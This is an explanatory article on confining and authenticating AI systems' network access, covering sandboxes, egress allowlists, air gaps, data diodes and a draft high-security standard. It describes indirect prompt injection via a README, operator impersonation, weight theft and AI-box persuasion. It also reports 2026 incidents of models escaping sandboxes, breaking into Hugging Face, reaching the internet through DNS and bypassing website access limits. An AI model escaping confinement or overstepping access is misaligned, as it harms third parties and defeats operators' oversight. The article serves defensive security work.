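# Restricting and authenticating an AI system's external communications

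## What external communication means for an AI system

Restricting and authenticating an AI system's external communications is the part of computer security that deals with the paths by which an AI system can affect, or learn about, anything outside the computer that runs it. Any such path is a channel, even if nobody meant it to carry information, and the machine, program or person at either end is an endpoint. An AI system with no channels could not affect the outside world, and nobody outside could give it orders or copy it, but it would also be of no use to anyone. Operators therefore keep some channels, close others, and check who is using the ones that remain.

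Most of the tools for restricting and authenticating an AI system's communications, such as firewalls, encryption, digital signatures and locked rooms, are older than modern AI, but the systems they now restrict are new. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. For some years people mostly used these models to answer questions, but developers now connect them to software that acts on their output. The combination, called an agent, can search the web, run programs, send email and spend money.

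### From a line of text to network traffic

A language model by itself has no network connection. It produces text, and another program has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, describes this as a contract. The programmer's software lists the available operations, the model's output names one of them in a fixed format, and the software (or Anthropic's servers) carries out the operation and returns the result. Each operation is called a tool, and the model's request for one is a tool call.

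*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent handles a user's request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The message first reaches a gateway, which checks whether the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The runtime, the conventional program that surrounds the model, then gathers the earlier conversation, stored notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools. It combines these into a single text, called the prompt, and runs the model on it. The model outputs a tool call containing the name of the weather tool and its arguments, such as a place and dates. The runtime parses the call, runs the tool, adds the forecast to the end of the text and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a call to the spreadsheet tool. The loop ends when the output signals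 that the task is complete or when the runtime reaches its limit on steps.

The request passes through two more stages between the tool call and the weather service. If the tool is a command or a script, a careful operator runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for an AI system's code and tools. The command requests a connection from the operating system, and the network then carries the weather request out and the forecast back. Traffic that leaves the restricted environment is called egress.

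An operator can refuse the request at each stage, but the stages differ in what they can detect. The runtime has the most context. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an administrator of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can write rules that deny a tool call, require human approval for it or allow it, and the program checks the rules in that order. But the runtime checks a command's wording before the command runs. Anthropic warns that rules that try to limit a command's arguments are fragile, because the same request can be written in many ways, and that a rule against reading a file does not stop a script that opens the file itself.

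A sandbox restricts a running program regardless of how the command that started it was written, and the same limits apply to every other program the command starts. Claude Code's sandbox allows no destinations by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Programs inside it can reach the internet only through a local connection to a proxy outside the sandbox, as Anthropic explains in an account of the design. A proxy is an intermediary that receives each request, checks it against a policy, and forwards or refuses it. The policy here is an allowlist, which permits only the destinations listed. The proxy's location matters because code running in the sandbox may be able to tamper with a check that runs there too.

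Claude Code's sandbox can cover less than an operator expects. It applies only to shell commands, so other tools need their own rules. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a software package is missing, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs the commands without it. An administrator can set an option that makes this a hard failure instead.

At the network stage, a firewall or an unplugged cable applies to every program on the machine, including any the operator has forgotten. But a simple firewall detects little beyond addresses and amounts of data, and it may also be on the wrong network. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where one request can trigger several searches before the customer's software receives anything back. The customer's firewall detects only a connection to Anthropic, so the customer has to leave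 the tool out of the request to close that channel.

### Why rules in the prompt do not enforce anything

The easiest restriction to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "contact only the weather service". This makes other tool calls less likely but not impossible, because the model receives the sentence as more input and no component checks the model's output against it. Anthropic describes the instruction files that users write for Claude Code as "context, not enforced configuration", and tells users who need a guarantee that an action is blocked to block it in software.

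The rest of the input may include text from strangers. When an agent reads a web page, the runtime adds the page to the same text that holds the operator's rules, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four agents they examined (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), and they point out that later text can override any security guidance that exists only in the prompt. They compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer and the runtime to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces limits on what each user may do rather than relying on users to obey them.

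Moving the rule from the prompt into program code is not enough on its own. In all four agents, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took control of that code would also control the checks.

### Addresses, names and keys

Once the runtime, the sandbox and the proxy have all let the weather request through, it needs a destination. Every machine that communicates over the internet uses an IP address, a number that routers (the machines that pass traffic along) use to deliver data. People and programs mostly use domain names, the readable names that appear in web addresses. The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the distributed directory that translates these names into IP addresses. The weather tool's computer sends the name to a DNS server and gets an IP address back. Names and addresses do not match one to one. A single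 address can serve thousands of unrelated sites, and a site can change its address at short notice, so an allowlist of names and an allowlist of addresses permit different things. The lookup also sends a message to an outside machine, so DNS is itself a channel for external communication.

Nothing so far shows that the machine at that address belongs to the weather service. To verify this and keep their messages secret, the two ends need cryptographic keys. A key is a number that makes an otherwise infeasible calculation easy. With a shared key, both ends hold the same secret number. With a public-key method, one end generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible.

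A message authentication code is a short tag, t = MAC(k, m), that the sender computes from a message m and a shared key k. The receiver, who also has k, recomputes the tag and compares the two. If anyone has altered the message, the tags will differ, and someone without k cannot produce a valid one. A digital signature serves a similar purpose but uses a key pair. The sender computes s = Sign(private key, m), and anyone can check the signature by running Verify(public key, m, s).

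An agent can check its operator's orders using either a message authentication code or a digital signature. Anyone who can check a message authentication code can also create one, because both tasks use the same secret key. An agent that checks orders this way could also forge them, and so could anyone who breaks into the agent. If the operator signs the orders instead, the agent needs only the public key, which can't be used to forge them. Neither method shows that a message is new, so an eavesdropper could record a valid order and send it again a week later unless the message also contains something that changes each time.

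A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. A certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the name, and browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server must also sign some data from the current connection with the matching private key. A fraudster can still get a valid certificate for a domain name they own, and a certificate doesn't show whether an intruder has taken over the server.

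TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind encrypted web connections, puts these parts together. The server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two ends agree on a fresh shared key without sending it over the network, then use it to encrypt the data that follows and detect changes to it. Usually only the server proves its identity; if the client does too, this is called mutual authentication. An observer between the two ends can see the IP addresses, the timing, the amount of data and often the domain name, but not the contents. The same limit applies to Claude Code's built-in proxy, which, as Anthropic notes, checks the name of the requested site and does not decrypt the traffic. The proxy can confine the weather tool to the weather service, but it cannot see what the tool sends there.

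### Three questions about every link

The weather connection raises three separate questions: whether the link may exist, who is at the other end, and what may pass along it. Firewalls, sandboxes and allowlists control whether the link may exist. Certificates, signatures and message authentication codes are used to verify who is at the other end. Content filters, limits on how much data can leave, and people who approve messages before they are sent control what may pass.

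Approving a connection, encrypting it, verifying who is at the other end and restricting what it carries are separate tasks, and doing one well doesn't accomplish the others. For example, an agent's allowlist may include a popular file-hosting service with a genuine certificate and sound encryption. But anyone can open an account there, so the agent could still upload a customer database to a stranger's account. Conversely, an operator may restrict a link to short, harmless-looking commands without ever establishing who is sending them.

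### Four threats

An AI system can exceed its task even when no attacker is involved. Suppose the weather agent fails to write to the user's spreadsheet and instead posts the table on a public document site, along with the home address it used to look up the forecast. Authentication would not catch this, because every endpoint is genuine. Preventing it would require either blocking the agent's connection to the document site or checking what the agent sends over it.

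In the second threat, usually called indirect prompt injection, an outsider hijacks the system through content it reads. The attacker needs access only to something the system will read. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical coding assistant with web access and a tool for running commands. A user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's README, the file that introduces it, telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program. If the runtime puts that file into the prompt and then runs the resulting command unchecked, the attacker's program runs on the user's machine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to put the protection in the surrounding software.

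Someone may also impersonate the operator. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an attacker who takes over the email account that an agent uses to send reports and then sends the agent malicious instructions through what looks like a legitimate channel. Unlike a hijacker, who hides orders in material that the agent should treat as data, an impersonator uses the channel on which the agent expects orders. Telling the agent to obey only its operator does not help unless something verifies the operator's identity. Checking the sender's address is not enough, because in this case the address is real.

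The last threat is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's gateway, sandbox or rules. An intruder might log in to a storage server with an engineer's stolen password and copy the weights to a machine in another country, even when the model isn't running. This traffic doesn't go through an agent's runtime, so checks on tool calls would miss it. The developer therefore has to restrict the machines that store the weights as strictly as those that act on the model's output.

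### The confinement problem and the AI box

The problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could give confidential data to someone else's program and be sure that it passed nothing back to its owner. Besides leaking data through files and messages, the program could encode it in the owner's bill or in the load it puts on the computer, which another program can measure. Lampson called the effect on load a covert channel, meaning a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. Lampson proposed instead that a confined program call only trusted programs or ones under the same confinement, and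 that the customer determine what goes into outputs such as the bill. If full enforcement is too burdensome, the customer can accept a cap on the rate of leakage, an approach developed in later research on covert channels. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Writers on advanced AI proposed something similar for machines more intelligent than people. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credits Eric Drexler with the proposal to confine such machines, physically or by rules, and examine their results in safety. Vinge thought this unworkable because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would get a year of thinking for every half minute of theirs, and would eventually produce "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested this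 on people who believed that sealed hardware with one text link to the programmers would be safe. Yudkowsky played the AI in two typed conversations of at least two hours each, and agreed to pay the human gatekeeper 10 dollars in one and 20 in the other if the gatekeeper did not let the AI out. When a correspondent remarked that Yudkowsky had talked his way out both times, Yudkowsky did not dispute it in his reply, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), but kept the transcripts secret. He rightly called the results anecdotal, since two unpublished conversations between humans show that a gatekeeper can give way but not how often one would. Later, Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol for more secure confinement that might at least delay harm, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) offered advice on building reliable sandboxes for programs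 of every level of intelligence.

Most of these proposals assumed that a useful system needs very little communication. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a box with a single output channel. Even if such a box works perfectly, the answers can mislead or persuade whoever reads them, so much of the debate was about the reader. The assumption does not hold for today's agents. Anthropic's guide for programmers explains that sending an email, looking up a current price and querying a company's database all require a tool, and each tool may add another channel. The guide also lists tasks that need no tool, such as summarising, translating and answering general-knowledge questions. For those tasks, an operator can still build something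 close to the old box, with the conversation as the only intended channel.

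## Listing every link and deciding which to remove

Even a model with no tools may run on a machine with a dozen connections. Servers fetch software updates, synchronize their clocks, send logs to monitoring systems and accept logins from administrators, and none of this traffic appears in an agent's list of tools. An operator who wants to restrict an AI system's communications therefore starts by listing every link, including those unrelated to the model's task.

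### Making the list

The operator first decides which machines the restrictions have to cover. These include the machines that run the model, run its tools and store its weights, some of which may belong to another company. Programmers often connect tools to a model through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to OpenAI's guide *Sandbox security*, some MCP connections start in the customer's environment and others start from OpenAI's service. The list should therefore record where each connection starts.

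No single method finds every link. Inspecting the hardware finds every network socket, USB port and wireless chip, whether or not anyone uses it. The configuration files list the outside services that each program is supposed to contact. Recording network traffic for several weeks can reveal contacts that nobody configured, such as a driver sending crash reports to its manufacturer, but it will miss a backup line that carries nothing until the main one fails.

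The operator then traces where each link leads. A server with no route to the internet may send its logs to a machine that has one, and a fault in that machine could open a path outside. Services that help the network run also belong on the list. NIST, the US standards agency, applies its guidance on controlling information flow to routing and DNS as well as to ordinary data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable state attackers, includes this guidance.

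For each link, the operator records both endpoints, which end starts the connection, what data it carries, which passwords or keys it uses, who is responsible for it and what would stop working without it. If nobody knows who is responsible for a link or what depends on it, the operator can disconnect it for a day and see who reports a problem. *AI Agent Security in 2026*, a checklist for developers, also begins with a list of every tool, credential and network route. It adds a table of decisions for different kinds of agent. For instance, an agent under evaluation gets no outbound network access, while a programming agent with a human supervisor can reach only an allowlist of software and documentation sites.

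The list soon goes out of date. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* said that thousands of researchers at the company constantly create, change and test environments, so a yearly review is of little use. It is safer for the network to refuse any connection not on the list, so that researchers must request new ones.

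### Choosing what to do with each link

An operator can remove a link, make it one-way, route it through an intermediary or leave it direct. Removal is the most reliable choice because it doesn't depend on any software working correctly. The operator loses whatever the link provided, though a local copy of the outside service can often supply most of it.

One-way transfer suits links that only need to carry information in one direction, such as incoming updates or outgoing logs. It cannot support anything that needs a reply. An intermediary such as a proxy allows replies and can check each message, but it is also a program that both sides can send data to, and a flaw in it can reopen the link. Direct access makes sense mainly where both endpoints are inside the restricted environment and checking every message would slow the work too much.

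The workload network connects sandboxes to whatever the tools need. To test a model's programming skill, an operator can usually put the test files, documentation and software on local servers and remove the outside route. A test that involves real websites needs a proxy with an allowlist. The cluster interconnect, which joins the accelerators (the chips that do the model's calculations), moves data too fast for a proxy to examine, so it has to be direct. The operator should run it on cables and switches that connect to nothing else. Thiergart and colleagues also propose that accelerators authenticate each other before they exchange data, without trusting the computers that host them.

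Management controllers are easy to overlook. Most servers contain this second, smaller computer, which stays on while the server is off and lets an administrator restart the server, watch its screen or reinstall its operating system remotely. The controller usually has its own network connection, which a firewall on the server's operating system does not cover. Operators generally keep the controllers because otherwise someone would have to visit the machine after every failed restart. They put the controllers on a separate network and make administrators connect through a single login machine.

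A cluster that sends nothing to the internet doesn't need to look up internet names. Its DNS server can hold only internal names and return an error for anything else. Forwarding unknown names to an outside server would leave DNS open as a channel out of the cluster.

Servers need accurate clocks to check whether certificates have expired, and investigators need them to put log entries in order. Servers usually get the time from an internet service, which requires sending messages out. A satellite navigation receiver on the roof can supply the time without transmitting anything. Someone nearby could imitate the satellite signal and set the clocks back, making expired certificates look valid, so a careful operator compares the receiver with a second clock inside the building.

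Software packages are ready-made components that programmers install from public collections, and many organisations keep a local copy, or mirror, of these collections. Some mirrors fetch a missing package as soon as a program requests it, which makes the mirror an intermediary, because each such request sends a message outside. If staff instead fill the mirror on a schedule, the cluster can get most of the same software over a one-way link, but users have to wait for anything new.

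Logs only need to travel outward, so they also suit one-way transfer. The operator has to protect them where they are stored, since an agent that could edit its own logs could hide what it had done. Guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend write-once storage for transcripts of agents' activity, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Login services need traffic in both directions, because the server has to receive a person's proof of identity and send back a decision. Many companies rent this service from an outside provider. An isolated cluster can keep its own directory of accounts instead, but someone then has to remember to delete an employee from both the cluster's directory and the company's main one.

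The remaining links don't use network cables. Staff can disable USB ports everywhere except at one supervised machine, and they can remove the wireless chips from servers or buy servers without them. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices from rooms that hold protected models. People are harder to restrict, because someone has to read the results and repair the machines. The operator can reduce the number of people with access and require two people to be present for sensitive work. Reducing the number is one of the measures that the research organisation RAND (2024) urged AI companies to take first.

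### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests unreleased models on a cluster of 40 servers. The tests cover programming and research tasks and do not need live websites. The researchers work in an office in another city. After listing the cluster's links, the developer might make these decisions.

| Link | Decision | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes to the internet | Remove; supply test material from local servers | The material may contain hostile instructions |
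| Accelerator interconnect | Direct, on its own cables and switches | An intruder on one server may reach the others |
| Management controllers | Intermediary: one login machine on a separate network | Whoever controls that machine controls every server |
| DNS | Remove outside lookups; internal names only | A later change of settings could restore them |
| Clock | One-way in, from a satellite receiver | A false signal could set the wrong time |
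| Software packages | One-way in, to a local mirror | A genuine package may contain malicious code |
| Logs | One-way out, to write-once storage | Log entries can carry secrets |
| Researchers' logins and jobs | Intermediary: a gateway with accounts stored in the cluster | An intruder may use a researcher's account or laptop |
| Removable media | Remove, except at one transfer station | Someone may copy more than they have approval for |
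| Radios | Remove the chips; no phones in the server room | The inspection may have missed a transmitter |
| Maintenance staff | Direct, in pairs | Both may be careless, deceived or bribed |

The cluster has no internet access in the ordinary sense, yet data can still leave it through the logs, the researchers' gateway, the transfer station and the staff. The gateway is probably the weakest of these because it carries data in both directions and dozens of people use it every day. The developer could close it by moving the researchers into the building. If staff also carried the logs out on drives, the cluster would have an air gap.

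### Air gaps and data diodes

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks, but people use the term for several arrangements. Local AI Master's *Air gapped AI deployment*, a guide for organisations that run models on their own machines, rules out anything that depends on a firewall but lets data cross on USB drives or through a one-way data diode. In 2024 OpenAI objected that the word was "underspecified" and understated the compromises AI services have to make because they are inherently connected. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* instead favours "flexible network isolation", which lets a system work offline, separated from untrusted networks, including the internet.

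Updates still have to cross the gap. Typically, a staff member downloads the update on a connected machine outside, checks the publisher's digital signature, and computes and writes down a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. They then copy the update to a drive and carry it to a transfer station, a machine inside the gap used only for transfers. Staff there check the signature and hash again, scan the files for malicious code, and copy them to the local mirror, where the servers get the update and install it. The drive stays inside because it could carry data out.

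Moving results out needs stricter rules than bringing data in, because an attacker would use the same route for stolen data. A researcher asks to export particular files, and staff convert them to a simple fixed format, such as a table of test scores, which has less room for hidden data than a free-form document. A second person reads and approves the table, then someone writes it to a new drive and records what left. This works for a few pages of scores, but nobody can read a million pages of transcripts, so researchers have to analyse those inside the air gap.

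An air gap leaves several risks in place. A signature shows who published an update but not whether the update is safe. Security fixes arrive late, so the software may be older and more vulnerable to any malicious code that gets in. The system also still shares a building, a power supply and staff with the outside world.

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. An ordinary fibre-optic link has a transmitter and a receiver at each end. In a data diode, the sending end has only a transmitter and the receiving end has only a receiver, so no setting or software fault can send data backwards. NIST's guidance lists hardware that enforces one-way flows as one way to control information between systems.

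Most network software relies on replies, so a diode needs a helper machine on each side. The sender's helper accepts a file and acknowledges it, as an ordinary server would. It then cuts the file into numbered pieces and sends them through the diode, often with some repetition, because the receiving side cannot send a request for a lost piece. The receiver's helper puts the pieces in order, uses a checksum to detect damage and passes the file on. If too much is missing, it discards the file and waits for the next scheduled transmission.

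Messages sent across a diode can be authenticated with digital signatures, which the receiver can check without replying. Challenge-response authentication does not work because the answer cannot travel back. The receiver should also refuse any update with a lower version number than the version it has, or an attacker could send a genuine old version with a known flaw.

An inward diode lets a cluster receive updates but not send anything back along the same line, while an outward diode lets monitors receive logs without letting anyone outside send commands in. Neither checks what passes through it, so an outward diode running at one gigabit per second could carry a terabyte of stolen weights in a little over two hours. Two diodes facing opposite ways make a two-way link, although the operator can inspect the traffic in each direction separately.

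### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, published in June 2024, describes a research network that refuses outbound traffic by default and keeps a short allowlist. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox through a software vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

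OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined the jobs one by one before letting them resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the new design. Code written by a model now has to run in a stronger sandbox. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the permanent permissions of programs and people. It also designed the new network controls so that an attacker could not reach the internet by compromising only one workload or supporting service.

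OpenAI also took live internet access away from its most advanced models during training and gave them what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* lists an internal search index, copies of web pages and a message board among the offline world's contents. A model can practise searching, browsing and working with other agents there without affecting a real website.

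On 20 September, a misconfigured DNS service gave a research model limited access to the internet from this environment. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until 1 October. It also added two separate blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, according to ynet's Hebrew news report *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes the model as finding a way out of an offline world that already existed, although some press accounts present the offline world as a response to this incident. So OpenAI had removed the obvious link, the one to the web, but a supporting service, DNS, still led outside.

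OpenAI set out the whole arrangement on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real machine) and an outer perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

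Even so, OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing requires external connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. After the July incident, it reduced the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When OpenAI later had its own models attack the environment, they gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services. The company applied software fixes, tightened the network restrictions and informed the suppliers.

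This is good evidence for treating supporting services as seriously as the model's own tools. These services are hard to remove because the people supervising the model rely on them. They also often run on software written for ordinary offices, where nobody expected attacks from the machines inside.

An offline copy of the web is also a service that the model can reach. If the copy fetched missing pages from the live web, it would act as a proxy. The operator therefore has to fill it through a separate process that the model cannot trigger, and it has to return an error when a page is missing. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend attacking every service that a model can access during training, such as the internet cache. Stored pages can also contain the same hostile instructions as live ones, although a hijacked model has fewer places to send anything when it is offline.

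Anthropic took a similar step in October, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. ynet reports that Anthropic's models had exploited weaknesses in real websites, got past access limits and submitted forms they should not have, and that Anthropic described the effects as minimal. Anthropic's decision applies to evaluation, whereas OpenAI's announcement is mainly about training. OpenAI's change does not affect the browsing features in its released products.

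### The draft SL5 layout

A stricter design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND proposed in 2024. Each level is a set of measures against one class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. RAND based the top level on advanced network isolation and acknowledged that some measures needed against the most capable states were not yet feasible.

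Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Their draft (version 0.1, March 2026) puts model development, training and internal use on a network with no connection to any outside network. This isolated network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Only code that has passed tests and been digitally signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. If an AI system designs and runs its own research experiments, it does so in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network, away from the weights.

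Incoming data first goes to a physically separate staging area. Automated screening checks it for malicious content, including text written to manipulate a model, and people review whatever is flagged. According to the draft, even the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker, so the staging area delays hostile data but catches only some of it.

Each enclave has to fit in one building, but the wider network may include several data centres and offices. Traffic between them crosses cables that pass through places the company does not control, so the draft requires each site to encrypt it twice, using two devices in series from different suppliers. Two matching devices at the other site remove the layers in reverse order. If one supplier's product has a flaw or a hidden weakness, the other layer still protects the data from someone tapping the cable. The idea comes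 from the US National Security Agency, which calls it the "Rule of Two".

As with TLS, someone tapping the link can still see the timing and amount of traffic. Double encryption also gives no protection if the attacker already controls a machine at one of the sites, because the encryptors will encrypt that machine's traffic like any other. The drafters are also unsure whether even several encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a state. An enclave also has a physical cap on its outgoing bandwidth, so larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that this could rule out training one model across several sites. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that sites could train separately and exchange model updates by drive once a day.

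Version 0.1 has no measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider threat, notes that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against misaligned AI, and leaves the rest to later versions. The air gap and the signed code help against both threats. The encryptors help less against a misaligned model, because they protect a link from outsiders but do not stop a model that already has permission to use it.

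### Whether the isolation is worth its cost

In October 2026 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. According to UNN, he called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefit would justify it for a company that did it alone.

The objection applies to an air gap around the whole data centre, which OpenAI has not built. Its researchers still run experiments remotely, while the models have access only to an offline environment, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. This avoids most of what Adler objected to, but someone who took over a researcher's account could use the remote connection. The SL5 draft instead extends the isolated network to offices, for example in San Francisco, so that researchers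 can stay in the city. Those offices would have to meet the same rules as the data centre, including shielded rooms, no wireless devices and an escort for anyone without the highest clearance. A company would save on relocation but spend much of the savings on construction, and it would depend on the long-distance links that the drafters are unsure about.

Even the less drastic changes caused what OpenAI described in August as "great cost and delays" to its research, and its largest planned training run of this kind was on hold at the time. Nobody yet knows how well training on stored pages prepares a model for the live web. But weak isolation also caused delays, and in July it led to the break-in to another company's systems. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July incident and stopped its most advanced training for eleven days after the September one.

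The labs seem to have the stronger argument for training and most testing. A stored copy of the web serves most of the same purposes, and a model that cannot reach real websites cannot damage them. Both companies acted within two weeks of each other, which also weakens the worry about acting alone, at least for this step. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the OpenAI engineer who denied that a sandbox was a simple answer still considered the problem solvable.

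Adler's doubt is stronger against a full air gap, but how strong depends on how the company uses its models. An isolated network cannot serve the public, so a company that earns its money from customers has to keep copies of its models on connected machines, and thieves can target those copies instead. The SL5 draft is meant for a different kind of company, one that is close to automating its own AI research and whose most valuable models are used mainly by its own staff. Such a company would lose less by disconnecting and would have more to protect. Because buildings and specialised hardware take years to prepare, the task force wants companies to start on those now, so that they could switch to the full standard within six months of deciding to.

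## Limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations

Most organisations cannot disconnect their AI systems from outside networks. A programming agent has to download software packages, and a customer service agent may have to look up a parcel in a courier's system. The operator controls these connections with an egress policy, a set of rules for outbound traffic. The safest kind is default-deny, which blocks every request that no rule permits.

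The opposite approach, a denylist, permits everything that nobody has thought to forbid. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an automated test of 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands collected from the code-sharing site GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of gap tested. These lists covered commands rather than destinations, but a denylist of destinations would be at least as hard to complete, since anyone can register a new domain name in minutes. Only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey is mainly about egress control, so much of the evidence on it comes from people describing systems they built themselves.

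### Building a default-deny policy

The operator first removes every route out of the sandbox except one that leads to a proxy. On Linux, Anthropic does this for Claude Code by running shell commands in a separate network namespace, a private set of network settings with no connection to the real network. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a security layer for programming agents that gets a similar result with an operating system rule that lets a program connect only to its own machine or to the proxy.

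To direct programs to the proxy, Claude Code puts the proxy's address in standard settings that many download tools read. Most database drivers ignore those settings, so they cannot connect even to a permitted host. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the hosting company Vercel instead redirects connections automatically, so programs need no settings. In both designs, a program cannot avoid the policy by ignoring the proxy settings.

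A proxy that serves several sandboxes also has to tell them apart. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running many programming agents on one machine, each Linux sandbox presents its own random token with every connection, so one agent cannot use another's permissions. Mutual TLS can serve the same purpose.

After blocking all outbound traffic by default, the operator needs to find out which destinations the tasks require. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes a proxy with an audit mode, which logs the requests it would refuse but lets them through. Audit mode provides no protection, so the operator should use it only on harmless test tasks with no confidential data. The log may include destinations that the tasks don't need. For instance, a package installer may send usage statistics to its maker. The operator can leave that destination off the approved list and check that the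 tasks still work.

Some products come with a ready-made list of allowed domains. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to its programming agent Codex, warns that finding the right domains can take trial and error and offers a preset list of about 70. The preset saves time, but it includes Google's main domain and several large code-hosting sites, so it allows more access than most tasks need.

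The same allowlist entry can mean different things in different products. In the firewall for GitHub's coding agent, an entry for a domain also allows all its subdomains. In Claude Code, an entry without a port number allows every port on that host, whereas *Tracekit Box* (2026), a sandbox built on small virtual machines, allows only the two standard web ports. An operator who copies a list from one product to another may therefore allow more traffic than they intended.

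The policy must also specify what happens when a program requests an unlisted host. Refusing the request immediately, with a reason, lets the program fail quickly. Tracekit Box can instead hold the connection for up to two minutes while a person decides, with at most 16 decisions pending at once. Claude Code normally prompts the user too, but a strict setting makes it refuse the request. Prompts suit a programmer at a desk better than an agent that runs overnight, and people who see many prompts may start approving them without reading them.

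Before each run, the operator should test one connection that ought to work and several that ought to fail, and cancel the run if any result is wrong. The operator should test an empty list separately, because Tuttle mentions empty allowlists that permitted every connection.

### What each level of filtering can detect

A web request has a method, such as GET to read something or POST to submit something, and a path, the part of the URL after the site's name. A filter that checks only the destination's address can't distinguish a GET from a POST.

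| Filter by | What it reads | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Address, port and protocol | Which site at a shared address the program wants | Keeping the addresses current |
| Domain name | The name in each DNS lookup | Connections that need no lookup | A DNS server that applies the policy |
| Server name in TLS | The name a program sends as it opens an encrypted connection | Path, method and contents, and whether the name is truthful | Little processing, but other protocols need separate rules |
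| Full request | Name, path, method and contents | Data in disguised form, and what the destination does next | Decryption, extra certificates and programs that stop working |

*AgentBouncer* illustrates the limits of filtering by IP address. At the operating system level, installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker are both connections to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The addresses of outside services also change, so Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, considers address rules insufficient for those services. Address rules work better for private networks and other fixed equipment, and unlike the other filters, they apply to every protocol.

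A policy that approves destinations by name still needs some address rules, because an approved name could lead to a machine inside the operator's own network. Tracekit Box looks up each name once, outside the sandbox, and refuses private addresses and the cloud metadata service, from which a rented server can fetch its own credentials. Claude Code refuses a name that leads only to the user's own machine or to the metadata service, but it allows an approved name to lead to a private company network.

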